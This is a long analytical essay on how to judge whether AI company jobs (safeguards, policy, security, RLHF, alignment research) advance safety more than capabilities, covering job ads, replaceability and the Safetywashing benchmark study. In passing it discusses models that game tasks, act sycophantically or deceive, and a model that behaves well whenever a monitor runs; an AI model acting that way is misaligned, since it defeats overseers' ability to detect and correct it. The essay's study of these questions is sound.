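Three advertisements for policy jobs on hacking show how much can depend on the team: Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026), OpenAI's *Model Policy, Frontier Cyber Risk* (2026) and OpenAI's *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager*.

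| | Anthropic, Safeguards | OpenAI, Model Policy | OpenAI, Product Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Govern who can use the most sensitive hacking-related abilities | Define how models should behave when a request involves hacking | Set rules for users and advise on product launches |
| Named contacts outside research and engineering | Governments, regulators, security specialists | Product teams, policy experts | Sales, legal, communications and global affairs teams, among others |
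| Salary | $285,000–$330,000 | $207,000–$295,000 | $261,000–$290,000 |

OpenAI's Model Policy job is a safety role. The new employee will study how attackers might use AI and turn the findings into rules and tests for the model. The most important duty is to draw the line between legitimate security research and help that could "materially enable harmful activity". The risks OpenAI mentions include AI systems that carry out attacks on their own. The employee will also look at over-refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request. Reducing these helps sales and also helps people who defend computer systems. Applicants can't tell how often OpenAI accepts a rule that would make the product less attractive.

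The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed this job as having direct high impact. According to the board's AI-written summary, the employee would analyse "regulatory trends" and "influence global standards for AI safety", but neither duty appears in the advertisement that OpenAI published in May 2026. The error seems to come from confusing rules for a model with public policy. The summary could have attracted people who wanted to work with governments and put off the security experts OpenAI was looking for. The board warns readers that AI wrote the text and asks them to report mistakes.

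The Product Policy job has many of the same duties, including drawing the line between security research and abuse. A reviewer who followed the 80,000 Hours families strictly might still reject it, because product work is on the list to avoid. That could be a mistake, since this employee will help set requirements for new products before they launch and might prevent more misuse than a colleague who writes rules for the model. But the employee will also work with sales staff and help customers use the company's tools. The role is borderline, and a reviewer would need to know whether the manager can delay a launch or only advise on it.

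Anthropic's policy lead role combines two jobs. The lead will manage the rules on access to Claude's most sensitive cyber abilities, which is clearly a safeguard, and will also be the company's "primary policy interface with government and regulatory stakeholders". The job title suggests that this second duty covers only cyber issues, but the duty as written has no such limit.

The government work could be quite technical. Anthropic would prefer someone who has coordinated testing before a model's release or told agencies about security incidents, and a government needs that kind of information. But the policy lead will also develop "policy positions", help set standards, and keep the company's cyber commitments "current" as standards change. Keeping them current could mean making them stricter or looser.

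### Why policy work is harder to judge

80,000 Hours says policy staff at AI companies contributed to a US executive order on safe AI. These employees know things about the technology that officials would struggle to learn elsewhere.

Companies have a conflict of interest when they help write their own rules, and this affects policy jobs more than security or research jobs. If an engineer stops a thief from copying a model, the company and the public both benefit. The value of a lobbyist's work depends on the company's position, and a skilled lobbyist for a bad rule does more damage than a clumsy one. Barnes's rule is against jobs that people would have to do badly to do good. To apply it to a policy job, he would need to know what the company wants from the government, which companies don't usually put in job advertisements.

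A reviewer can look for evidence in the company's public statements and in the bills it has supported or opposed. The draft bill that Rob Wiblin accused Anthropic of circulating is relevant evidence. Someone who thinks the bill would weaken oversight should want to know whether the policy lead in Washington would promote it. If the lead would not, and would spend most of the week on access rules, a job board can reasonably list the role.

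Anthropic has also advertised for a Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Cyber Harms, with the same salary range. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, the lead will manage the analysts who respond to malware and cyberattacks. This job is easier to accept as safety work because the board's summary mentions no work with governments.

### Communications and support roles

The main task of OpenAI's *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* is to write and edit system cards, which explain how a company tested a new model, what risks it found and what it did about them. Governments and outside researchers rely on documents like these because they usually can't run the same tests themselves. The role would still fail a quick review, because OpenAI has filed it under marketing and 80,000 Hours advises against marketing and communications roles by default.

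The most valuable duty is to decide "what caveats should be highlighted" and where the evidence needs more support. An editor who does this well could stop a company from hiding a worrying result in vague language. But OpenAI also wants the editor to find the "narrative thread" and work with product marketing and launch teams. An editor who only makes the company's case more readable is doing public relations. Applicants should ask who has the final say when a researcher wants to include an embarrassing result and the launch team doesn't.

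OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* is a support role. The manager will track safety reviews for new models and products, run the process for handling incidents, and make sure lessons from each launch improve safeguards for the next. OpenAI says it needs someone to "streamline" its safety reviews, which could mean catching more problems or delaying fewer launches. It also asks for strong knowledge of content moderation, so some of the work may concern ordinary abuse rather than catastrophic risk.

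80,000 Hours tends to favour this kind of support for a safety team. A good manager could prevent a serious warning from getting lost between departments. The advertisement leaves unclear what happens if a review is unfinished on launch day. If the manager can only record the problem, the job has much less influence than its duties suggest.

Some research jobs at OpenAI have a similar role in launches. The duties of the *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* range from letting the public influence a model's values to helping reduce the risks of major releases "in a timely manner". The strongest reason to count this job as safety work is its duty to turn outside testers' findings into rigorous tests, since independent checks can reveal problems that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. The work on public input may be worthwhile, but it is less directly connected to preventing a catastrophe.

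### Security roles

Security roles are the easiest to defend as safety work, since even a reckless company wants to keep its models from competitors. Barnes argued in 2024 that the world is better off if OpenAI's models don't leak.

Reviewers still have to find out what the engineer protects. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board has listed two security jobs at Anthropic, "Software Security Engineering Manager, Secure Frameworks" and "Security Controls Assurance Lead". From the titles, the first person might build tools that help other engineers write safer code, and the second might check that existing protections work. Either could help keep a model's weights safe, or could spend most of their time showing business customers that their data is secure.

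The case for counting a security job as safety work is strongest when the engineer protects the model weights or the computers that store and train the models. The case is weaker for an engineer who protects customer invoices, but it still has some merit because attackers often break into an ordinary office system first and then move towards something more valuable. It therefore makes sense for job boards to accept a fairly wide range of security jobs, though they should be stricter about jobs that mainly help the company pass its customers' security checks.

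### Does stopping misuse help with misalignment?

Safeguards roles deal mainly with people who misuse a model, but some job seekers worry more about misalignment, where the model itself pursues goals that nobody intended. For them, the value of a safeguards job depends partly on whether work on misuse also helps with misalignment.

People debated this under *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post by the then-new head of the company's Safeguards team. The team builds filters that check every exchange with Claude Opus for dangerous content and for attempts to trick the model into producing it. It also uses probes to look for signs of danger in a model's internal activity. The head said the modelling was hard because the line between helpful and harmful content is so thin, particularly in cybersecurity.

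One commenter argued that this work reduces the chance of disaster much less than work on misalignment does, because misuse is the smaller danger and is closer to being solved. Anthropic's filters also protect only the models that Anthropic runs. A criminal could use another company's model, steal one, or download a free one, and the commenter estimated that the free ones were only 6 to 12 months behind the best. Research on misalignment might improve safety at several companies, whereas better filters at Anthropic probably wouldn't.

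The head of Safeguards replied that companies copy one another's good practices, and that Anthropic's safeguards had influenced his own work when he was at Google DeepMind. He also said that Anthropic planned to keep publishing the research behind its safeguards. This fairly answers the claim that the benefits stay within one company, but it doesn't address stolen models or developers who have no interest in safeguards.

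Another commenter thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods, and perhaps the politics, could carry over to misalignment. The commenter thought a person who deliberately aimed for this might do about as much good as someone on Anthropic's alignment team, but by default would still send people who worry about misalignment to the alignment team.

The methods probably carry over only partly. A company that already checks every conversation for weapons advice has many of the tools it needs to check an AI agent's actions for sabotage, and its staff have practice handling false alarms. But a misuse filter mainly has to deal with dishonest users, while a misalignment monitor has to deal with a dishonest model, which may know how the monitor works and behave well whenever the monitor is running.

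Helping someone build a biological weapon is a severe harm in itself, so a board can list good roles in preventing misuse without relying on this argument. The argument matters more to someone choosing between two listed jobs. A safeguards engineer who builds monitors for AI agents can credibly claim to be working on both problems, while the enforcement lead, who manages analysts looking for human hackers, has a much weaker claim.

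## Whether the work advances safety more than capabilities

A job can have a genuine safety purpose and still bring more powerful AI sooner. OpenAI's Alignment Science researcher role, for instance, involves testing for models that game their tasks, and OpenAI wants to use successful methods in its products. A model that does its tasks honestly is safer, but also worth more to customers. Advisers can compare the two effects with the differential progress test, which a job passes if it advances safety more than it advances dangerous capabilities.

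The test grew out of a general idea about technology that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called it "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom doubted that governments could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence which technologies came first. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, later explored when and how such a policy could work.

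Bostrom was writing about whole technologies. A government can fund a vaccine without funding a weapon, but in AI, safety and capabilities are often properties of the same model, and one training run can change both. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applied his idea to individual research projects, and 80,000 Hours uses similar reasoning about jobs. One employee has far less influence than a government on the order in which technologies arrive, so the employee's effects are much smaller and harder to see.

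Someone can accept Bostrom's idea without wanting AI to slow down. In the same paper, he argued for developing superintelligence early. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that superintelligence would help with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology.

### The rule of thumb against acceleration

80,000 Hours suggests, as a rule of thumb, that readers avoid work if one of its primary effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It calls the rule "pretty reasonable" while nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but doesn't think the rule settles every case.

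Taken literally, the rule would exclude some safety research, because a job can have more than one primary effect. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for work that probably reduces risk more than it increases it. Whether a job qualifies can depend on what the research is and how widely the company shares it.

80,000 Hours also thinks some kinds of capabilities work speed up AI progress much more than others. In 2024 it guessed that building larger models, with more data and computing power, contributed the most. It thought fine-tuning finished models and building applications contributed less, though good products attract investment, which pays for larger models.

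That guess now looks wrong, because companies use reinforcement learning after a model's initial training to teach it new skills. OpenAI's Synthetic RL team does this kind of work. A "post-training" job title therefore doesn't show that the work is harmless.

80,000 Hours also allows an exception for an unusually responsible company whose progress might keep reckless competitors out of the field, if such a company exists. Some people reject all these exceptions and think it is never acceptable to speed up AI without a plan for making it safe.

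### A simple model of the trade-off

A short formula shows what people are disagreeing about:

net effect = s − r × d

- s is the amount of risk the work removes
- d is the number of days by which it brings transformative AI forward
- r is the risk that each of those days adds

The numbers in this example are only illustrative, and the units of risk are arbitrary. Suppose a research job removes 10 units of risk but brings transformative AI forward by 2 days. If each lost day adds 1.5 units, the lost time adds 3 units, and the job reduces risk by 7 units overall. If each lost day adds 6 units, the lost time adds 12, and the job increases risk by 2 units overall.

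The result changes sign at r = s ÷ d, which is 5 in this example. Two advisers could agree about what the researcher does, how much it helps and how much it speeds up the company, yet one would call it a safety role and the other would tell people to avoid it because they disagree about the danger of losing a day. An adviser who thought both values of r equally likely could average them to 3.75, get a net effect of 2.5, and so recommend the job despite thinking it had an even chance of doing harm.

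Nobody can look up r. It is high if safety researchers need a lot of time that extra staff or better tools can't replace. One expert gave 80,000 Hours an example with invented numbers. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, and humanity has only 5 years after AGI arrives before someone causes a catastrophe. Researchers could do half the work in those 5 years, so they would need to do the other half before AGI arrives, which takes 10 years. If AGI is less than 10 years away, every day lost makes failure more likely.

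Someone who expects researchers to learn most of what they need from models that are close to dangerous would choose a much lower r. They would value an extra year of work on today's models less than a month of work on later ones.

The formula leaves out a lot, including an employee's influence on colleagues. It also gives every day equal weight, though a day just before the arrival of transformative AI may matter far more than a day now.

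### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard hard case. People choose between a model's answers, and the company uses their choices to build a reward model that guides further training.

RLHF helps get a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and many people consider it an alignment technique. It also helped turn systems that only continued text into assistants that people would pay for. 80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF has been useful for controlling models, but says it has also arguably sped up the whole field.

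Hendrycks and Mazeika were suspicious of work that trains models on people's preferences about summaries, answers and computer code. People prefer smarter answers, so this training may simply make a model more capable. They suggested that researchers who wanted to avoid this could instead work on more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

Another expert who replied to 80,000 Hours disagreed about how dangerous the extra usefulness is. The expert argued that aligning a language model makes it more useful but doesn't much improve the underlying model's understanding of the world, which many researchers see as a main cause of misalignment risk. But the expert also warned that useful models can lead companies to spend more on training larger ones. RLHF could therefore have little direct effect on d but a large indirect one.

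Even the safety benefit is open to dispute. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that nobody could sell profitably because it occasionally kills babies. If researchers fixed the fault, the company could sell the robot and everybody would be better off. With a much more powerful system, researchers might fix the everyday failures that put customers off but leave a rarer, catastrophic one. Their work would then remove a reason not to release the system, and the safety benefit could be negative.

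These arguments concern the invention of RLHF, and resolving them wouldn't settle whether to join a feedback team now. The method is already used across the industry, so a new employee can only improve it. Someone who made reward models better at detecting dishonest answers could make a good case that s was larger than r × d. The case is weaker for Anthropic's reward model job, because better capabilities are one of its stated aims.

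### Measuring safety separately from capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed measuring whether a method advances safety more than capabilities. They suggested that researchers first check how much the method improves a safety measure, and then whether it also improves general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images or scores in video games. They called unwanted gains in general ability "capabilities externalities".

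One example is anomaly detection, in which a system spots inputs unlike those it was trained on. More accurate image models were generally better at this, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a more accurate model. But some methods improved detection without making the model much more accurate, so they made it safer than ordinary progress would have.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined the safety tests themselves. They wanted to know whether models get better scores on these benchmarks simply by becoming more capable. Their method had four steps:

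1. They collected language models' scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. Each model's result on this combination became its capabilities score. The combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models.
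3. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, with higher scores always meaning safer.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and each set of safety scores. It is 100% if both put the models in the same order, −100% if the orders are opposite, and near zero if they are unrelated.

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

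| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups of people alike | 33.2% |
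| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. Their correlations with the computing power used in training were similar, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 81.6% for ETHICS. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on one of these tests and announce progress on safety.

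The choice of measure can make a big difference even within one topic. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and researchers want AI models' confidence to match how often they are right in the same way. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy, so a model can improve its score just by getting more answers right. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

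GPQA and QuALITY are in the table because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues concluded that many methods in this area are really ways of improving capabilities. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from correlations. A researcher might use GPQA's difficult questions to test whether a non-expert can catch a model's mistakes, and would then measure the non-expert's success rather than the model's score. But a team that reported only higher GPQA scores would deserve the criticism.

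A property with a high correlation can still be important, but Ren and colleagues argued that future models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. In the formula, this argument mainly lowers s. It doesn't show that a particular method brings transformative AI forward, which would raise d.

The negative correlations help in choosing which problems to work on. More capable chat models were more sycophantic and contained more information that could help someone build a weapon. Companies can't expect these problems to disappear as models improve, so they have a greater need for people to work on them.

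The figures are from 2024, and the models included Llama-3 and Mixtral. Ren and colleagues recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change. A benchmark that measured safety well for those models may not do so for the agents companies train today.

### Why a benchmark result can't classify a job

An adviser can't tell from a job's main benchmark whether the work advances safety more than capabilities. Ren and colleagues compared how benchmark scores relate to capabilities across different models, but an employee usually works on improving one model. That employee could make the model more truthful without making it more capable, even though TruthfulQA scores rise with capabilities across the industry.

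A method can also speed up AI without improving any capabilities benchmark. For example, a bank may be more willing to buy a model that resists jailbreaks, and the company selling it can spend the revenue on training a larger one. Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements would miss this effect because it happens through sales. Jailbreak resistance had a negative correlation with capabilities, so work on it looks like safety work by that measure.

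Many safety roles have no suitable benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and hidden behaviours planted in a model because those areas lacked well-established tests. OpenAI's misalignment researcher will build new tests for deception, so nobody could know in advance how closely the results would correlate with capabilities. Security and policy jobs have even less in common with the listed benchmarks.

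Researchers also can't get r from benchmarks. At best, they could estimate how much a method helps safety relative to capabilities, but people would still disagree about how much a lost day matters.

The research can still help an applicant ask better questions. Someone interviewing for an alignment job could ask which results the team uses to judge its success, and whether a larger model would improve them without the team's help. If it would, the applicant should ask what else the team contributes.

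Ren and colleagues also described "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety research because it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. That is a problem for any board that judges jobs mainly by their teams, as Barnes has done with OpenAI.

### What the experts told 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours contacted 22 people it considered well informed for a survey on roles that advance capabilities, and half of them replied. It used the replies to write its June 2023 career review, so they predate most of the products and scandals that now shape the debate. They are still useful because the experts gave their reasons, and many of their disagreements fit the formula.

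Several experts disagreed about how much one more person would advance capabilities. Expert 8 thought one more capabilities researcher would make almost no difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would be an increase of 1 in 6,000. Expert 10 also thought an individual engineer or researcher usually had a small effect, which the benefits to safety and to the person's career could easily outweigh.

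Expert 9 thought the field was small and that its best people made a large share of its progress. This seems to describe a frontier company better. Most people at a large conference aren't working on the most capable models. If only 300 of those 6,000 authors mattered to the arrival of transformative AI, adding one more would be an increase of 1 in 300, which is 20 times as large as 1 in 6,000. Someone a frontier company would hire is also unlikely to be an average researcher.

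The experts also disagreed about r. Expert 3 thought the harm from bringing AGI closer completely outweighed any benefit from learning about the technology or influencing colleagues. Expert 8 doubted that reaching AGI sooner would make it much less safe, as long as people who worry about AI were in a better position by the time it mattered. Expert 1 wanted the companies to slow down a little, but would have given different advice if convinced that an extra month of capabilities progress did much more harm than an extra month of alignment progress did good.

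Some experts cared as much about secrecy as about the type of research. Expert 5 strongly opposed publishing advances, releasing models openly or making AI companies look profitable, because these attract more people to the field. Expert 3 could accept some capabilities research if a careful team kept it private, but expected most teams to publish too much and become secretive too late. A job board would struggle to apply this advice, since companies rarely explain in a job listing what they will publish.

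Expert 11 cared most about trust between the first few companies to develop transformative AI, and thought capabilities work was probably good if it improved that trust. The expert's example of a worthwhile contribution was a 1-percentage-point drop in one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. Nobody could measure that, and the expert advised people who couldn't judge such things to avoid capabilities research.

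Expert 6, who gave the most practical advice, was most worried about "AGI-bottleneck" work, such as making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world. The expert advised people to avoid this work, even if they would learn a lot from it, unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or they could carefully limit the harm. If a project aimed at alignment might also affect a bottleneck, the expert advised people to discuss it with others first, but thought they would usually be right to go ahead.

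Expert 6 argued that one project with a different aim is unlikely to add much to a problem that many other projects are trying to solve directly. This is a good argument for considering a job's purpose, even though its effects are what matter. Thousands of people at AI companies are trying to make models more capable, so someone studying deception probably won't move that work forward much by accident. The argument has exceptions, and RLHF may be one of them. It also doesn't apply to someone whose stated job is to improve both safety and capabilities.

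Expert 2 thought some safety research that overlaps with capabilities was worth pursuing because a complete solution would need it. Anyone applying the strictest version of the differential progress test would leave that work to people who cared less about safety.

### Can slower progress add risk?

So far, r has been positive, meaning that each day transformative AI arrives sooner makes things worse. Some people think an earlier arrival also has benefits. If they are right, r is lower than it seems and could even be negative.

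The best-known argument is that computing power would keep growing during a delay, creating what people call a hardware overhang. When researchers made a breakthrough, companies could apply a huge amount of computing power to it at once, and models might go from fairly harmless to very dangerous in a short time. Steadier progress would give people more time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments more time to adapt.

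Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours survey made a similar argument about money. If companies spend more on training now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when they are close to AGI. The expert admitted that this spending would probably also fund some work on AGI bottlenecks, and that a lot of alignment research doesn't need the most capable models.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the companies, objected that the supply of chips doesn't grow independently of AI. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, he pointed out that AI companies were buying chips faster than Nvidia could make them, which gave manufacturers a reason to increase production. Faster AI progress could therefore create more of the hardware that the argument's supporters consider a danger. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI has used this kind of argument to defend fast development while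 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large investments in computing power. It says this casts doubt on Altman's sincerity but doesn't refute the general argument.

The overhang argument is a poor guide to individual jobs. It couldn't justify OpenAI's chip design vacancies, because those jobs would add to the hardware. It might support some work on larger models, but only if an employee could expect today's progress to make later progress smoother rather than just bring it forward.

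Expert 4 thought that if AGI came sooner, fewer organisations would be building it at the most dangerous time, which could make agreement easier. But people who worry about AI would have less time to reach senior positions. The expert thought the considerations on both sides were of similar size and advised against confidence in any answer.

Some companies argue that they must stay ahead because they are more careful than their rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They thought that even a team that could might reduce risk more by spending the money on safety research. Anyone who uses this argument to defend a capabilities job should explain why that company would use its lead well.

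### The case against safety research at AI companies

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued that even technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should be expected to do more harm than good. If he is right, a job board should reject most of the roles it currently considers safest.

Ellen thought safety researchers couldn't catch up because they are trying to invent general ways to contain AI systems while engineers keep making those systems more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also thought safety research helped the companies, because methods for inspecting and aligning models make it easier to turn them into products. Research on dangerous abilities could also inspire colleagues to build them.

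Ellen added that competition changes people's jobs after they join. Managers can tell a safety researcher to work on something else, and the researcher must agree or leave. He had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on its Gemini models, but he couldn't confirm it. He also argued that a serious-looking safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, influence politicians and reassure customers.

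*Several promising software engineers have asked me* supports part of this case. According to the essay, making a superintelligence safe takes far more resources than making it work, yet the leading companies spend most of their resources on making it work. A few extra safety researchers wouldn't change that balance much.

Hilton replied on behalf of 80,000 Hours that it disagreed, and referred Ellen to its published articles. He didn't respond individually to the four objections, which vary in strength.

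The claim that safety researchers can't catch up applies to universities and nonprofits as well as companies, because researchers everywhere will fail if nobody can contain these systems. A project can also be useful without solving the whole problem. A researcher who showed that one model was dangerous might persuade a company or a government to delay it, even without knowing how to make it safe.

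The commercial objection is stronger for some jobs than others. A researcher who makes AI agents more reliable makes them easier to sell, but one who publishes evidence that the company's models deceive people may drive customers away. Ellen's worry about inspiring colleagues applies most to people who test for dangerous abilities. A company can reduce that risk by limiting who sees the results, but this also makes it easier to hide bad news.

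His point about reputation is harder to answer. The company's image benefits from having a safety team at all, and no single researcher adds much to that. But if every researcher ignores their own small contribution, the company still gets the whole benefit. This is partly why Ellen wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to jointly stop recommending these jobs, which would send a much clearer signal than one person turning down an offer.

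A commenter replied to Ellen that the companies might well develop superintelligence with or without people who worry about safety, and that it would be much better to have such people involved. The commenter argued that if a worried researcher refused a job, the company would hire somebody less skilled and less concerned, and its safety team would look almost as good to the public. The commenter also thought even capabilities jobs were probably beneficial, because managers can't dismiss a worried engineer as easily as someone whose whole job is safety. Ellen answered that he didn't yet know of any researcher who had blown the whistle on their own company.

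The commenter argues that d is small because somebody else would do most of the same work anyway. The same reasoning must make s smaller too, since a company that can easily replace a capabilities engineer may also be able to replace a safety researcher.

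## What would happen if someone else were hired

If a company fails to hire one candidate, it will usually try to hire another. Applying the counterfactual-hire test means asking what would happen if this candidate did not take the job, including who would take it instead. Followers of effective altruism call this idea replaceability. 80,000 Hours promoted it from the start, and its cofounder Benjamin Todd revisited it in the organization's article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). His example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, someone else would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so her true impact is smaller than 100 lives.

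People apply this idea to frontier companies in two opposite ways. Someone tempted by a capabilities job can argue that taking it does no harm, because the company would fill it anyway. Someone who wants more safety-minded people inside the company can argue that one of them should take the job for the same reason. The first argument works only if the replacement would do much the same work, and the second only if the replacement would do something different, so anyone who uses both about the same job needs to explain how they fit together.

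### "Someone else would do it"

80,000 Hours has a mixed record on the first argument. Its early article on unethical industries, *The replaceability effect*, claimed only that taking a harmful job does somewhat less harm than it first appears to. In a comment under Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd denied that 80,000 Hours had ever put someone's net direct impact in a harmful career at zero. But in the 2015 article he admitted that the organisation had sometimes suggested direct impact was typically near zero, and had used this to partly defend potentially harmful jobs. He apologised for being slow to correct the idea and was especially concerned that it had put people off good jobs, including at 80,000 Hours.

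Todd's main objection is that replaceability shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If a job does a lot of harm and half of the effect remains, the person who takes it still does a lot of harm.

In its career review, 80,000 Hours gives more specific reasons to doubt the argument that someone else would fill the job anyway at frontier companies. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, which could increase the harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so turning down an offer may leave a team one person short. OpenAI's roughly 700 openings in March 2026 are consistent with a shortage, though they don't show how long each job stayed empty.

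There is also a moral objection. Todd points out that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* generally advises against seriously harmful jobs, even for people who expect that someone else would take the job if they didn't. Many of the hidden harms, such as damage to a person's character and reputation, don't depend on who else would have been hired.

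The same article suggests a rough threshold for exceptions, which is that the counterfactual benefits should be about 100 times the harms, or between 10 and 1,000 times, depending on a person's moral views. The rule excludes benefits that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't exclude harms that would have happened anyway. This guards against people excusing themselves too readily, though it may look unfair to the job.

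### "Better us than them"

The second argument came up in the comments on Raemon's call to drop OpenAI from the job board. JackM wrote that if OpenAI didn't hire an effective altruist, it would hire someone less concerned about safety. He thought there were so many talented machine learning researchers that removing roles from the board would hardly slow the company down.

Raemon replied that being a safety-conscious person at OpenAI didn't seem to help very much, judging by the people who had left. He expected one more hire to be slightly harmful, though close to neutral because someone else would otherwise fill the role. He thought OpenAI was good at hiring competent people and moving them into harmful capabilities work, and that an offer suggested the person would be slightly better at that work than the runner-up. He thought joining was worth discussing only for effective altruists at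 around the 99.5th percentile in keeping their own judgement under social pressure.

JackM answered that changing OpenAI from inside was very hard, but that success could matter enormously. That is a reason to take small chances seriously, but an applicant can't tell from it whether they are more likely to help than to make things worse. Raemon's evidence is also incomplete, because people who resign in protest are easier to hear from than people who stay because they find the work useful. He said he respected a couple of people who were still there.

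How much it matters who is hired depends largely on how much freedom the job gives. A misalignment researcher decides which failures to look for and when a reassuring result needs another test, so someone who understands the danger may do very different work from someone who doesn't. An engineer who speeds up training has fewer such choices. In information security, the more skilled engineer is probably the better hire, whatever either candidate thinks about AI risk.

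A safety-minded employee could also influence colleagues. Expert 8 in 80,000 Hours' survey thought much of the benefit of AI safety researchers came from their influence on their field and employer, and so wanted people who worry about AI to work in many kinds of role. Expert 10 recommended spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well and the rest on questioning the company's decisions, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer. In a capabilities role, the employee would gain that influence by doing well at the work that causes the problem.

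Expert 4 would recommend taking a capabilities role to lobby colleagues only if the role was very senior. The expert also warned that colleagues could influence a newcomer to dismiss the risk. If that happens, the company ends up with much the same employee as if it had hired a runner-up who wasn't concerned about the risk.

Oskar Schindler is the best historical example in favor of taking a harmful job, and 80,000 Hours cites him as a justified exception. He ran munitions factories for the Nazis, protected 1,200 Jewish workers and deliberately kept production inefficient. Another factory owner would hardly have done the same. But Schindler helped partly by doing his job poorly on purpose, and Barnes has ruled out advertising jobs that call for that.

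### A worked example

Suppose a candidate has an offer for a safety role and another job to fall back on. The candidate's net effect is:

candidate's work in the role − runner-up's work in the role + what the runner-up adds elsewhere − the job the candidate gives up

With invented units of good, it might look like this:

| | Strong runner-up | Weak runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's work in the role | 10 | 10 |
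| Runner-up's work in the role | −7 | −1 |
| What the runner-up adds elsewhere | +2 | 0 |
| Job the candidate gives up | −4 | −4 |
| Net effect of accepting | 1 | 5 |

The duties and the candidate are the same in both columns, and only the runner-up differs. If the candidate's other job were worth 6 instead of 4, the net effect would be −1 with the strong runner-up and 3 with the weak one, so whether the candidate should accept would depend on the runner-up.

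The company might also fail to hire anyone else. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the strong runner-up would turn the job down and the company would leave it empty. In that case the runner-up adds 2 elsewhere whether or not the candidate accepts, so accepting is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The expected value of accepting is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5, more than double the 1 it would be worth if the runner-up were certain to take the job.

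Replaceability also applies to the fallback job, which is easy to forget. If the runner-up for that job would produce 3 units there and nothing otherwise, the candidate gives up only 1 unit by leaving it. The net effect of taking the other job, when it has the strong runner-up, is then 4 units instead of 1.

In a capabilities role, the runner-up's next job can add to the harm of accepting. Suppose the candidate would do 10 units of harm and the runner-up, being less skilled, would do 8. If the runner-up then fills a place at a rival company that would otherwise have stayed empty, and does 6 units of harm there, accepting adds 8 units of harm, not the 2 that people usually cite as an excuse. If the candidate also gives up a useful job worth 4, the net effect is −12, only slightly better than the −14 the candidate would have calculated by ignoring replaceability.

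### How good are the runners-up?

Almost no candidates know who the employer's second choice was. 80,000 Hours suggests that candidates ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. The answer may be useful, but an employer trying to recruit someone has a reason to make them feel irreplaceable.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd said that even the top few candidates for jobs at organisations working on the problems 80,000 Hours cares about sometimes differ a lot in how much they would contribute. He thought the best candidate might plausibly have twice the impact of the next. In that case, at most half of the best candidate's impact would have happened if someone else were hired.

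Todd thought this could be true even after hundreds of people had applied. If ability followed a bell curve, the average gap between the best two applicants would shrink as the pool grew, from about 0.54 standard deviations with 10 applicants to 0.36 with 100. But Todd thinks useful skill has a "heavy tail", with a few people far above the rest. A larger pool is then more likely to include one of those few, and the gap between first and second can widen. Employers still have to recognise the exceptional person, and interviews are an unreliable way to do it.

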